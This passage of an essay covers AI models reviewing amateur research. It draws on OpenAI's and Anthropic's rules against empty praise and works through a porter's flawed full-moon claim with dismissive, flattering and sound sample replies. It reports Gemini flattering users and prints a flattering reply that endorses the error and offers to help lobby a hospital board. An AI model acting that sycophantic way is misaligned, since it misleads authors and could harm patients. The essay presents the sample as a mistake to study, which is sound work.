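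The prompt also mentions that some people have been fooled into thinking they are doing real research. This counteracts flattery but may bias the model towards rejection. An author can test for that bias by using the same prompt on a sound but little-known paper. If the model condemns that paper too, its verdict is weak evidence against the author's own. Even with the prompt, Gemini flattered people, so eggsyntax, the essay's pseudonymous writer, dropped it from the recommended models.

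The second step is to state a specific, measurable hypothesis, publicly register what it predicts, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong. Charlie Steiner objects in the comments that much good science doesn't work this way, since researchers also make observations, build instruments and explain existing results. Eggsyntax largely agrees but worries that people who have been misled will seize on any exception. For a reviewer, Steiner's point matters more. The plumber's survey could be right even though he registered nothing in advance. Registering a second survey would make it more convincing, because nobody could then suspect him of leaving out the homes that didn't fit.

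An author whose idea passes both steps should write the shortest, clearest version of it, link to the data and the AI evaluation, and explain why it matters in only one sentence.

### What developers ask of their assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules against empty praise. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. Two of its five core values bear directly on reviewing. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and where it is uncertain. A model that followed this value would admit which checks it had skipped. The same article says that supporting human agency means helping people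 understand, choose and act for themselves. That is a reason to tell the plumber how to test his claim as well as what the reviewer thinks of it.

The version OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier was blunter about validation. In it, OpenAI asked the model to respond to a user's work like "a firm sounding board" and not a sponge that hands out praise. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Between the two versions, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

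Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that seeking the truth can take courage, and its examples include disagreeing with experts and engaging critically with speculative ideas instead of offering "empty validation". It also says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". These principles rule out rejecting the plumber because corrosion specialists disagree with him, or approving of him because he has worked hard.

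Neither company's principles can settle how much a particular error should count, or when disagreement with specialists is reasonable. The plumber's paper is a hard case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document teach little about hard cases because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once.

The reviewer also has to judge when a theory is a sign that its author is unwell. Anthropic's *System Prompts* includes April 2026 instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 to voice concern, and avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved, if a user seems to be losing touch with reality. Reasonable disagreement with Claude doesn't count as a sign of this under the instructions. Professionals also find this hard to judge. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's chats saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but Brooks's own therapist didn't think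 he was psychotic. A reviewer with only a manuscript has far less information. It should judge the theory on its evidence, and express concern about the author only if he mentions something like going without food or sleep, as Brooks did.

These instructions apply in Anthropic's own apps but not to its API, so a reviewing tool that a conference builds on Claude would need its own instructions. Written rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report on the October update, reports that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully meet the new Model Spec.

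### Three replies to one claim

Suppose a hospital porter submits this short manuscript:

> For 12 luner months I wrote down every fall on my ward at night. There were 60. Half of them, 30, came near the full moon, meaning up to seven nights before or after it. The full moon comes only once a month, so it must be making patients fall. A 2107 study at another hospital found the same.

The misspelling of "lunar" and the impossible year are surface errors, but his definition of "near" is a critical one. It covers the night of the full moon and the seven nights on either side, which is 15 of the roughly 29.5 nights in a lunar month, or 51%. About half the falls should therefore happen on those nights even if the moon has no effect.

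A dismissive reviewer might write:

> This manuscript falls well below scholarly standards. The author cannot spell "lunar" and cites a study from the year 2107. Researchers have repeatedly failed to find effects of the moon on health, and a porter's notebook does not change that. The author should consult the literature before making such claims.

A flattering one might write:

> What a fascinating discovery! You spent a year collecting data that most hospitals overlook, and it's striking that half of all falls happened around the full moon. To make your case even stronger, you could include more wards, add a graph and discuss possible mechanisms, such as moonlight disturbing sleep. Your work could change how hospitals protect their patients. Would you like help writing to the hospital board?

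A sound reply would be longer:

> You claim that the full moon makes patients on your ward more likely to fall. Your log clearly does not support this, and an effect of the moon remains about as unlikely as it was before you began. You count 15 nights in each lunar month as near the full moon, which is 51% of all nights. If the moon had no effect, you would expect about 30.5 of your 60 falls on those nights, and you recorded 30. Rewording the paper cannot fix this, but a new log could test a narrower claim. You could choose three nights in advance: the full moon and the nights just before and after it. Counting only each patient's first fall would keep one unsteady patient from distorting the total. Among 60 such falls, you would expect about 6 on those nights by chance. A total of 11 or more would happen by chance only about 4% of the time and would be worth showing to a researcher. A total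 near 6 would be evidence against a large effect. I did not check the study you cite, and I cannot tell from this text whether your log includes every fall. Two surface errors did not affect the verdict: "luner" should be "lunar", and the year 2107 is wrong.

The verdict in the dismissive reply is right, but the porter doesn't learn why his argument fails. He could correct the spelling and the year in a minute and send the paper back with its critical error intact. The earlier research is a fair reason to start with low odds, but the reviewer uses it instead of examining his log. This reviewer might accept the same argument from a doctor who typed it neatly.

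The advice in the flattering reply would suit a real discovery but wouldn't expose this mistake. If he included ten wards and recorded 600 falls, about 305 of them would come near the full moon by chance, and the larger number would look more impressive. The letter to the board could harm patients. If the hospital moved night staff to the 15 nights around the full moon, patients would have less help on the other nights, when about half of the falls occur.

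Changing the manuscript in two ways tests whether each reply responds to the evidence. If the porter corrected both surface errors, the sound reviewer would only have to cut the last paragraph of the reply, but the dismissive reviewer would have no specific criticisms left. If he had instead recorded 45 of the 60 falls near the full moon, the sound reviewer would have to change the verdict, because chance alone would produce a total that high less than once in a thousand times. The reviewer would then have to look for other explanations, such as whether he worked more shifts on those nights. The dismissive reviewer could still send the same reply, and the flattering reviewer would need to change only the word "half".
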